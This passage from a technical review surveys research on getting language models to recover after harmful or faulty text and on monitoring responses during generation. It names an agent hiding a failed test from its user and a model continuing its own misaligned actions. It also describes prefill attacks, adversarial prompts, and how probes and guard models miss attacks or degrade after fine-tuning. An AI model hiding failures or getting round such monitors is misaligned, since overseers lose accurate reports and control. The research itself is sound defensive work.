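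The same three histories would test it. The evaluator could put one fixed request, such as an invitation to hide a failed test from the user, at the end of a long session. In the clean version, the agent's earlier work is honest. In the faulty version, the evaluator changes one earlier step so that the agent has already hidden something small. A short session with the same request gives the baseline rate. The request has to stay the same because a model may rightly change its tone or priorities late in a session when the user asks it to.

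Continuation tests place an agent in a task where misconduct has already begun and count how often it continues, stops, or tells the user. In one such test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 more readily continued text containing its own supposed misaligned actions. As with prefill tests, the evaluator still needs ordinary sessions to measure how often misconduct starts.

How often an agent starts misbehaving and how often it continues both matter. Suppose an agent that has begun to misbehave continues at each step with probability c. An episode then lasts 1/(1 − c) steps on average, which is 2 steps if c is 0.5 and 20 if c is 0.95. Two agents that start equally rarely can therefore differ tenfold in how much misconduct they commit. An agent may also stop without mentioning what it did, so the evaluator should separately count how often agents disclose their misconduct.

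### Testing whether front-loading is the cause

None of these experiments varied where the training signal fell. A developer could do so by training two copies of one base model on the same data, giving the training signal equal weight at every position in one copy and less weight at later positions in the other, while keeping the total weight the same. Both copies would then continue from clean and faulty histories at, for example, positions 20, 200 and 2,000 of a response, and at the start of a new turn.

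If front-loading weakens recovery, the front-loaded copy should do worse than the other copy mainly after faulty histories at late positions, and the gap should shrink at the start of a new turn. If it does just as badly after clean histories, it is worse at writing late text regardless of the history. If both copies decline equally, the cause is something they share, such as the tendency to continue a pattern.

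Ordinary long generations could hide the difference in recovery. In the two-state model of slips and recoveries, suppose the evenly trained copy slips with probability 0.001 per token and recovers with probability 0.05, while the front-loaded copy slips half as often but recovers with probability only 0.02. In long responses, the first is off course about 2.0% of the time and the second about 2.4%, a gap an evaluator could easily take for noise. But after a slip, the first takes 20 tokens on average to recover and the second takes 50.

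## Training a model to recover

More ordinary safety training does little for recovery, because its demonstrations start from a clean prompt and contain nothing to recover from. To teach recovery, a developer has to train the model on responses that have already gone wrong. The developer must find these faulty prefixes and decide what the model should do after them, and both choices limit what it learns.

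### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues used the simplest method. A recovery example contains a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The model receives the request and the harmful tokens and learns to write the refusal next. The full loss is

α × average of [−log P(r | x, h≤k)] + (1 − α) × average of [−log P(y′ | x′)],

where x′ and y′ are ordinary requests and responses. The first term covers only the refusal, so training doesn't directly raise the probability of the harmful tokens before it.

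The original training pipeline of Llama-2-7B-Chat isn't public, so the researchers fine-tuned the released model on 256 such triplets. Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The ordinary requests came from Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The chat model itself had written the responses, so the second term kept the model close to its previous behaviour. The researchers set α to 0.2.

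The table gives the percentage of harmful replies before and after this training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 supplied tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 supplied tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 supplied tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings, nothing supplied | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |

The training also helped on the last two tests, which supply no part of the response. Both work largely by making a harmful opening more likely, so a model that can recover from one should do better on them. The optimised text still succeeded half as often as before, perhaps because it stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the model after the opening.

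The training slightly reduced the model's general quality. Its win rate on AlpacaEval against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The augmented model lost less of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the training.

All the supplied openings in these tests were shorter than the longest ones in training, so a low failure rate at 40 tokens does not guarantee a low rate for longer openings.

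The examples also read oddly, because the refusal can begin mid-sentence, so a developer has to construct them. The same method could teach other kinds of recovery if the developer replaced the refusal with a corrected calculation or a safe answer to the request. Someone would have to write those replacements or generate them with another model.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes changing the objective instead of the data. The developer chooses a set of recovery tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, and a collection of harmful prefixes. Training then adds a penalty at each position t of

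μγᵗ⁻¹ × (1 − probability that the next token is a recovery token),

averaged over the harmful prefixes. Here μ sets the strength of the penalty and γ, which is at most 1, can make it weaker at later positions.

Past the harm horizon, the harmfulness of the response is settled, so only this penalty and the KL divergence from the base model affect the optimum. Let p₀ be the base model's probability of a recovery token after some prefix, p the trained model's probability, and β the penalty's weight μγᵗ⁻¹ at that position. The cheapest way to raise p₀ to p is to multiply the probabilities of all recovery tokens by one factor and those of all other tokens by another. Training therefore has to minimise

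β(1 − p) + p log(p / p₀) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p) / (1 − p₀)].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log[p / (1 − p)] = log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] + β.

The optimal log-odds of recovery are the base model's log-odds plus β. If the base model writes a recovery token with probability 0.1%, its log-odds are about −6.9. A shift of 5 raises the probability to 13%, with a KL divergence of about 0.5 at that position. A shift of 10 raises it to 96%, with a KL divergence of about 6.4.

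These are probabilities for a single token. If the 13% chance applied independently at each of 20 successive tokens, the model would begin to recover within them 94% of the time. A moderate penalty might therefore be enough when a few more faulty tokens would do little damage.

A discount makes the cure front-loaded too. The table uses μ = 10, γ = 0.98 and the same base probability of 0.001.

| Position | Shift in log-odds | Chance of a recovery token |
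|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 6.8 | 48% |
| 50 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.1% |

A stronger penalty does little to help the model recover later in a response. Doubling μ extends the range over which the chance of recovery stays above one half by only about 34 tokens. Setting γ to 1 keeps the shift the same at every position, but the total divergence from the base model then grows with the length of the response.

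The table assumes that a prefix has the same weight in the penalty as in the KL term. In Young's objective, the weights can differ because the penalty averages over the chosen harmful prefixes, while the KL term averages over responses the model writes itself. If a prefix is a thousand times as common in the chosen set as in the model's own responses, the shift is a thousand times larger. At the exact optimum, even the discounted penalty at token 200 would then make recovery almost certain.

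Real training may never get near that optimum. The penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of recovery has size βp(1 − p), which is about 0.001β when the probability of recovery, p, is 0.001. For a recovery example whose target starts with the only recovery token, the gradient has size 1 − p, or 0.999. The two losses therefore behave very differently when recovery is rare, although Young presents the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples. The examples are probably the better way to start, and the penalty might be useful later, once the model recovers fairly often.

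Young's analysis is mathematical and includes no trained model. It also counts recovery as successful once a recovery token appears, although a token such as "I" can start many sentences that aren't refusals. A developer would still have to check what the model writes next.

### Recovery later in the response

A model that learns to recover from a harmful opening may still fail when the harmful text comes later. Lyu and colleagues tested this with three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained the first on ordinary refusals and the second on refusals that follow 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For the third, they made 32 versions of each refusal, each cut off at a random point and followed by the same 50 harmful tokens. They chose the version in which the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer rather than restart a refusal, and trained the model to write the original refusal after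 the harmful tokens.

The table gives the percentage of tests in which each copy failed to return to a refusal.

| Training | 25 tokens inserted in a refusal | 100 tokens inserted in a refusal | 25 tokens at the start | 100 tokens at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Harmful opening, then refusal | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Harmful text inserted in a refusal | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

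Both kinds of recovery training helped in both situations, but each copy of the model did better in the situation it was trained for. On harmful openings, the gap was small for Llama-2. For Gemma-2-9b-it, the copy trained on insertions did worse than the copy trained on openings at every length, failing to recover 29.2% of the time after 100 tokens, compared with 22.6%. A developer would probably do best to mix the two kinds of example.

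The comparison slightly understates what recovery examples can do. Lyu and colleagues always used 50 harmful tokens in training, whereas Qi and colleagues varied the number from 0 to 100. Training at one length may partly explain why recovery declines sharply beyond it. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, the copy trained on openings failed in 4.2% of cases after 50 supplied tokens but in 20.6% after 75.

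In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues try to complete the change that safety training began, without showing the model any examples of refusals after harmful text. The paper is the conference version of the work that counted tokens with a higher probability under the base model than under the aligned one. At each position of a harmful answer, the method finds the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model. It then adds a penalty proportional to the square of the trained model's logit for each of those tokens.

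The trained model also learns to match a teacher, whose logits are 1.2 times the aligned model's minus 0.2 times the base model's. The teacher therefore exaggerates whatever safety training changed. Bach and colleagues used 330 harmful request-and-answer pairs for the penalty and grade-school math problems for the distillation. The percentage of harmful replies after a supplied opening fell in all four models they tested.

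| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 |

General benchmark scores changed little, mostly by less than a point. But on Llama-2, the only model in the direct comparison, recovery examples lowered the rate of harmful replies to 0.8%, so the more complicated method had almost no advantage. On Qwen-2.5, it left nearly half the replies harmful.

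It isn't obvious why the penalty works. The tokens it targets are mostly punctuation, formatting and other structural elements, and few are explicitly harmful words. Because the penalty applies to squared logits, it also pulls each logit towards zero, which lowers positive logits but raises negative ones. Some of the benefit may come from the exaggerated teacher rather than from the penalty.

Before the extra training, Qwen-3 explicitly considered safety in 145 of 384 replies, but 136 of those were still harmful. According to Bach and colleagues, this reasoning usually came after the harmful content. After training, the model considered safety in 231 replies, of which only 35 were harmful. An evaluator who counted mentions of safety as recovery would therefore have greatly overestimated how often the original model recovered.

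A different approach reduces the influence of the faulty text itself. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026) presents PRESTO, a method that limits how much attention the model pays to the tokens of a harmful prefix. It addresses a weakness of training on recovery examples, which can make a refusal very likely while harmful tokens still rank high among the alternatives. In a test that targets this weakness, PRESTO improved the average score on the StrongREJECT safety benchmark by up to 4.7 times across three open-weight models.

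Paying less attention to harmful text makes sense if the model only has to refuse, but it could be a disadvantage if the model has to correct a particular mistake or warn the user about something it has already written, since it needs to attend to that text to do so.

### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Supplied prefixes may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. On-policy distillation avoids this problem by training the model on its own outputs, so it is well suited to correcting loops and compounding errors in long answers.

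Chen and colleagues tested whether such training does more than additional training on fixed texts. They took models they had already compressed and partly repaired, and trained two copies of each from the same checkpoint with the same problems, learning rates and number of steps. One copy learned from responses written by the teacher, and the other from its own responses.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3-1.7B, compressed to an average of 2.79 bits per weight.

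| Benchmark | Starting point | Teacher's responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 44.6 | 44.3 | 54.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 20.6 | 23.2 | 45.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.3 | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 41.5 | 42.7 | 59.1 |

The copy that learned from its own responses did better in all 16 comparisons, which covered two models, two levels of compression and four benchmarks. Training for two or three times as long on the teacher's mathematics responses brought almost no gain. The on-policy method also gave additional rewards for correct answers, which may explain part of its advantage.

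This stage also took much less compute than the initial repair on fixed texts, at 57 GPU-hours against 820 for a 4-billion-parameter model. But it couldn't have replaced that repair, because immediately after compression the models scored zero on almost every benchmark that required them to generate an answer. Their own responses would have contained almost nothing worth reinforcing.

For safety, the main weakness of training on a model's own responses is that a well-aligned model writes almost no harmful openings to recover from. A developer can solve this by supplying a harmful opening and letting the model write the rest.

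### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had produced models that sometimes backtrack (return to an earlier step and revise it) without having been shown examples. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that this ability gave little protection when the reasoning started badly. They took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the others continue from there. The share of safe answers from the largest model fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

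The influence also worked in the other direction. When the least safe model continued from the largest model's reasoning, its share of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. The models seem to have followed whatever reasoning they received, good or bad.

The training method in the paper, RECAP, uses this tendency to create practice in recovery:

1. Take a harmful request and supply up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model.
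2. Take a harmless request and supply reasoning from a model that refuses too much.
3. Let the model finish the reasoning and write an answer.
4. Reward the final answer alone, and update the model only on the tokens it wrote itself.

Half the safety prompts include supplied reasoning. A model that follows this reasoning to its conclusion earns a low reward whether the right response is to refuse or to help, so it has to learn when to do each.

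Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model on 2,000 safety and refusal prompts and 3,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with a copy that received the same reinforcement learning but without supplied reasoning. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
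| Harmful requests with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Requests that disguise their harmful purpose | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made this model less helpful on harmless requests, but training with flawed starts did not. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same large gain when it had to continue unsafe reasoning, from 80.5 to 98.1. Its helpfulness on harmless requests was 96.8 with either method, so flawed starts don't always improve that score. Responses used a similar number of tokens overall, though the reasoning on safety prompts was slightly longer.

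In smaller experiments, the model became safer as the supplied passages of flawed reasoning grew from 100 to 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Supplying safe reasoning instead gave worse results than supplying none. Peng and colleagues explain that the model could earn a high reward by continuing the safe passage, without learning to correct anything.

The source of the flawed reasoning mattered much less. A Qwen3-4B model did almost equally well whether the reasoning came from a Qwen-based model or a small Llama model. A developer may therefore be able to use one set of flawed passages for several models.

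The method depends on the model already recovering some of the time. It compares a group of responses to the same prompt and discards the prompt if they all fail or all succeed. The Llama model already gave safe answers after unsafe reasoning about 45% of the time, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures. If the model recovered only once in a thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 responses would contain no successes. In that case, a developer would first need to train the model on examples of recovery.

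### How far the training reaches

The safety methods use different amounts of faulty text in training and testing.

| Method | Faulty text in training | Faulty text in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Up to 100 tokens at the start | 5 to 40 tokens |
| Harmful text inserted in refusals | 50 tokens at a random place | 25 to 100 tokens |
| Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning | Up to 500 words of reasoning | 200 words, or all the reasoning |

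When Peng and colleagues replaced the Llama model's entire reasoning with unsafe text, 98.1% of its answers were still safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The final answer begins after the reasoning ends, so the model gets a new chance to refuse. The depth of this recovery is therefore different in kind from that in the other experiments, although it looks much greater. A test that supplies the first 200 words of the answer itself could be much harder.

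A developer who wants a chat model to recover in the middle of an answer should include faulty answers among the training prefixes, even if the model also reasons before answering. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports near-100% refusal after prefixes of thousands of tokens by intervening during generation, without changing the model's weights.

Needless refusals are harder to compare because the studies used different tests. AlpacaEval and general knowledge benchmarks can test whether a model still answers ordinary questions, but they contain few of the requests that models are most likely to refuse by mistake, which sound dangerous but are harmless. Peng and colleagues did test such requests. When they supplied flawed reasoning only for harmful prompts, helpfulness fell as the share of those prompts rose. This supports also training the model on the reverse case, where it starts towards an unnecessary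 refusal and has to return to a useful answer.

A model trained on recovery examples learns whatever response the developer wrote after the faulty text, which has usually been a refusal. Rewarding the final answer instead allows any response that the reward model scores highly, including one that corrects a false premise and then helps. The result depends on the quality of the reward model. If it gives every refusal a high score, the model will learn to refuse.

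Young points out that refusing halfway through may sometimes be worse than finishing the response and adding context. For example, an answer about coming off a medicine could break off after explaining how to reduce the dose but before warning about withdrawal symptoms. A good recovery would keep the accurate part and add the missing warning. None of the safety experiments here tested for this kind of recovery.

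### Learning to make mistakes first

Training a model on errors followed by corrections might teach it to make the errors as well as correct them. Some of its additional recoveries would then come from making more errors.

Leaving the faulty text out of the loss, as both Qi et al. and Peng et al. did, removes the most direct way that training could make the model more likely to write it. A developer who included the text by accident would be fine-tuning the model to write harmful openings, and a few steps of such fine-tuning can undo a model's safety. Even when the text is left out, its probability could still change, because the same weights produce both the faulty text and the recovery.

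Training on clean prompts as well gives the model practice at starting correctly. When Peng and colleagues supplied flawed reasoning for every harmful prompt, the trained model was less safe than when they supplied it for half of them. They think the model relied on the supplied text and did not learn to begin safe reasoning by itself. It still did better than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so supplying flawed reasoning every time reduced the benefit but did not eliminate it.

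The results on clean prompts are evidence against the objection, at least for final answers. The Llama model trained with flawed starts in half its safety prompts answered harmful requests safely 99.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On disguised requests, however, the model trained with flawed starts did worse than the other early in training and did better only later. A developer who stopped training too soon could have a model that recovers well but starts badly more often.

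The evidence on reasoning is less clear. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that plans something harmful and then rejects the plan gets the same reward as one that reasons safely throughout. Peng and colleagues report that their models reflect on their reasoning more often and frequently revise unsafe or mistaken steps. The models may be catching more of their errors, or they may be making more. To find out, an evaluator would have to count how often the models begin reasoning unsafely after a clean prompt, before and after training.

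Training that makes a model slip more often might still be worthwhile if the model also recovers much faster. In the two-state model of slips and recoveries, suppose training doubles the slip rate from 0.001 to 0.002 per token and raises the recovery rate from 0.005 to 0.05. In a long response, the share of tokens off course falls from about 17% to 4%, but the number of slips more than doubles. That change would be good for private reasoning on a mathematics problem but bad for an agent that can delete a file or send a message before it corrects itself.

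## Checking for drift during generation

A developer can also check each response as the model writes it, without changing the model's weights. If a check finds harmful text, the program running the model stops or replaces the response. Some of these checks also help explain why models fail to recover, because they use information that the model itself computes partway through a harmful answer.

### Starting a new turn in the middle of a response

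The assistant header is the part of the chat template that marks the start of each model turn. During safety training, it comes just before almost every refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* inserts it again partway through a response:

1. After every 100 tokens or so, the program makes a temporary copy of the response. It reuses the model's stored computations for the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to process them again.
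2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy.
3. It tests whether the model now treats the text as harmful.

The third step has two versions. In the look-ahead version, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the program ends the real response with that refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy. The probe version generates no text and instead uses a linear classifier, called a linear probe. The program takes the model's hidden state at one of the header tokens, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds the results, and stops the response if the total is too high.

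Claude Sonnet 4 rarely refused after long harmful openings, but with the look-ahead version it refused more than 95% of the time after 500 supplied tokens. Across four test sets and depths of up to 2,500 tokens, it refused at least 90% of the time. The researchers could not test the probe on this model because the API gave them no access to hidden states.

One would expect the look-ahead result from a shallowly aligned model, because the header begins a new turn. The program puts the model at the start of a turn more often, but does not make it better at changing course in the middle of a sentence.

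The look-ahead version therefore depends on how well the model refuses at the start of a turn. The researchers also tested prompts designed to get around safety training. With these prompts, the models wrote the harmful text themselves. The table shows the average attack success rate on 50 AdvBench requests, with a check every 25 tokens.

| Model | No check | Look-ahead | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
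| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5 | 19.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 31.5 | 5.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 |

Look-ahead was much weaker on the two models that were easiest to attack. The probe worked on all four.

### How far to trust the probe

To train the probe, the researchers cut harmful and harmless responses to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they inserted a header and recorded the hidden state after it. On held-out text, the probe classified more than 99.5% of such points correctly. It also stopped nearly 100% of harmful responses at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, five times the length of the longest text in its training data.

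One weakness is that the probe could have learned to recognise one model's writing style rather than harmful content. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful training texts came from the same kind of fine-tuned GPT model as the openings in the depth test, while the harmless texts came from public collections of conversations. The probe also flagged harmful text by four other models in the tests with adversarial prompts, which is evidence against this explanation. A more direct control would be to have the fine-tuned GPT model write harmless answers and count how many the probe flags.

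Results on other data also suggest that 99.5% is unusually high. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and reported their F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms. The probes scored 99% on WildJailbreak but 83% and 84% on two other datasets.

Later fine-tuning can weaken the probe too. After 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction tuning, it still stopped over 99% of harmful responses with 100 supplied tokens. But after 200 steps, one kind of adversarial prompt succeeded against the probe on Gemma-2-9B 42% of the time, up from 2% before. Developers should retest a probe after every change to the model, using more than one kind of attack.

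### Asking the model or using a separate classifier

The simplest alternative is to ask the model whether its response so far is harmful. Another is to run a separate classifier, often called a guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 or IBM's Granite Guardian. *Any-Depth Alignment* compared all of these on Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of harmful text. The false-alarm columns show how often each check flagged the model's answers to MMLU, a general knowledge test, and to the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in XSTest.

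| Check | Harmful responses stopped, four test sets | False alarms, MMLU | False alarms, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | 79.2–93.6% | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model | 95.0–99.2% | 3.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 13.2% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 3.1% | 8.6% |

The probe had the best results here, and its highest false-alarm rate on the seven ordinary benchmarks was 1.8%. On adversarial prompts, Granite Guardian did slightly better than the probe on all four models listed earlier, with attacks succeeding at most 0.5% of the time. Asking the model worked equally well for Llama-3.1 and Gemma, but 62.5% of attacks on Qwen2.5 still succeeded. Like look-ahead, this method relies on the model acting on what it recognises.

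Tests that use text the model didn't write may also make its self-judgement look too reliable. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions. The models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it. This bias was strongest for actions the model had produced itself, and much weaker or absent for text written by someone else.

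The bias also made it harder to tell good code from bad. In one test, a model rated a random working patch above a random faulty one with probability 0.99 when the patches appeared in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it rated its patch in the same response that contained it. More reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written something had little effect, so the conversation's structure seems to matter more than the claim of authorship. Developers who rely on a model to judge its own output should therefore put that output in a user message in a new conversation.

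### What hidden states say about knowledge

The probe's success means that a model's hidden states after the inserted header differ systematically between harmful and harmless responses. "Unaligned later positions" therefore describes what the model does at those positions and has little bearing on what it can recognise.

But the probe measures what the model computes after it receives the header, which may differ from what it computes while writing. Probes on the last ordinary token were consistently less accurate. In Gemma-2, internal features associated with refusal stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful passage, then became active at the inserted header. The model may combine the evidence of harm into a clear signal only when a new turn begins.

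A linear probe also doesn't show which property it has detected. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, with over 98% accuracy on data like the training set. On new datasets, accuracy often collapsed, in one case to zero. The researchers also replaced the dangerous part of each harmful prompt with something harmless, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful, apparently because they had learned the phrasing of the requests. A simple classifier based on word counts did almost as well as the probes on the original data.

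These tests used prompts, but a long harmful answer provides much more evidence than a single question. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, harmful and harmless cases overlapped at the start of the response and became easier to separate as the response grew, so the probe was using more than the request.

The information need not come from alignment training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well as they had on the base models. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming language. Still, if a base model already represents much of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, alignment training mainly has to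 teach the model how to respond to each.

A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. Look-ahead is better evidence of this, because the model itself has to refuse. On a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe stopped nearly all harmful responses, while look-ahead did much worse. That model apparently represented the harm without reliably acting on it, even at the start of a new turn. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found a similar gap with factual errors. Probes could detect likely errors, but adjusting the hidden states in the direction the probe found did not correct them in any of the seven models tested.

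This suggests that front-loaded training often fails to teach a model to change course when it recognises harm at later positions. That would explain why a few hundred recovery examples can have such a large effect. A direct test would run the same probe on a base model and its aligned version, using the same harmful responses, and compare the results with how often each model recovers.

### Checks in deployed systems

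Anthropic and Google both use probes to watch for misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange during generation, and a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

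Training such a probe involves its own problem of where the signal should fall. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so an ordinary loss would teach the probe to flag the harmless beginning of an exchange that turns harmful later. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the loss at token t the weight

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ),

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens where the probe sees no harm count for little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large penalty. The averaging prevents a single alarming word from stopping a response. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, address the same fault by requiring several tokens to support each decision.

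Averaging over too much text can instead hide a short harmful passage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for cyberattack requests. A linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of attacks placed in very long inputs, because the harmful part was a small share of the text. Taking the highest weighted average over any ten-token window reduced the misses to 3%. These probes read only the user's input, but averaging over a very long response would probably hide a short harmful passage in the same way.

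Separate guard models that run during generation use more compute. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) compared three checks on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, each set to flag at most 5% of safe validation responses.

| Check | Unsafe responses detected | Added time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model of the same size | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 71.8% | 1.6% |
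| Small trained add-on that shares the model's weights | 83.6% | 3.5% |

With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the detection rates fell to 61.0%, 48.5% and 59.5%. These are far below the near-perfect rates in *Any-Depth Alignment*, perhaps because that paper's test openings were long and plainly harmful. How much a guard slows generation also depends on the size of the model it protects. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that one probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, while an 8-billion-parameter guard takes nearly 500 to read a 10,000-token response. The guard in that comparison reads the entire response at once, whereas a streaming guard stores its earlier computations. By using the model's own hidden states, *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) added only 0.82% to 2.26% to the total running time of a 122-billion-parameter model.

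Rankings of these detectors depend partly on who runs the test. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector, which reads internal states, substantially outperformed open guard models. *PGuard* reports an average F1 score of 0.737 for the same detector on responses, below all six separate guards in the comparison.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when harmful responses are rare. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a check detects 84% of harmful responses but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about one in 600 flagged responses will be harmful. It therefore helps to have a second classifier examine flagged responses before any are blocked. Long responses are also more likely to cause a false alarm because they are checked more times. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate at each of 100 independent checks, about 10% of harmless responses would be flagged.

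Broad filters can affect many ordinary users. According to the announcement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation passed flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The LessWrong commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card* puts the share of a user's normal queries affected at roughly 5%. Handing the request to another model is less disruptive than refusing, and the new response starts without the faulty prefix.

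### When to stop a response

*FreoStream* (2026) points out that a check during generation has to judge an unfinished response. If the check comes too late, harmful text reaches the user. When a program checks every 100 tokens, up to 99 harmful tokens can appear before the next check, unless the program holds back unchecked text.

A guard can also stop a response too early. In *PGuard*, 86.3% of detected unsafe responses were flagged within the first tenth of their length. This may reflect good early detection, but some of the flags may have been premature. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), human annotators marked where the unsafe content began in 300 responses, and two streaming guards often intervened before that point, probably because they were reacting to keywords. *SentGuard* (2026) judges whole sentences instead and caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences, but it also flagged 7.4%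 of safe ones.

A check can also interfere with a model that has learned to recover. For example, a reasoning model might consider a harmful plan and then reject it. A check that stops the response at the plan would prevent the model from reaching a safe answer. To reduce this risk, a developer could apply a stricter threshold to the final answer than to the private reasoning, or use flags in the reasoning only to trigger closer checks on the answer.

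### Choosing a combination

Each measure leaves different failures uncovered.

| Measure | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Training recovery | Faults similar to the training examples, wherever the model runs | Unfamiliar or longer faults, and damage from later fine-tuning |
| Checking during generation | Content the check can recognise, even late in a response | Text already sent, other kinds of drift, and copies of the model run without the check |
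| Refusing prefills | Openings supplied through the provider's service | The model's own slips, and open-weight models |

Recovery training is the only one of the three that users of an open-weight model can't simply switch off, though they can undo it by fine-tuning. A company that hosts its own model can use all three. If recovery training fails in 5% of cases and a check misses 15% of those failures, 0.75% of cases get through both. The 15% figure assumes that the check is no worse on the cases where recovery fails, which may be false if both have trouble with the same disguised requests. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so combining different kinds of check helps. The developer should still test the whole system.

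None of this protects against drift that isn't plainly harmful. A harm classifier isn't designed to flag a wrong total, an invented date or a false assumption about what the user wants. An agent that hides a failed test may write nothing that looks dangerous. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful behaviour in models that fine-tuning had made misaligned. The probes ranked a random harmful case above a random harmless one between 75% and 95% of the time, which is too low to rely on a probe alone.

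*Detection Without Correction* found that, in all but the smallest models, a model's confidence in its output indicated factual errors at least as well as a probe did. It recommends combining the two. Where possible, a developer should check the work directly, for example by running the code or recalculating the total. An agent needs such a check before each action it can't undo.

When a check finds a mistake, the program can delete the faulty text, which the model cannot do itself, and let the model continue from the last point that passed the check. The experiments on running totals suggest that this would often work better than leaving the mistake in place and asking the model to correct it. Deleting the text is no longer enough once the user has relied on it or the agent has acted on it.
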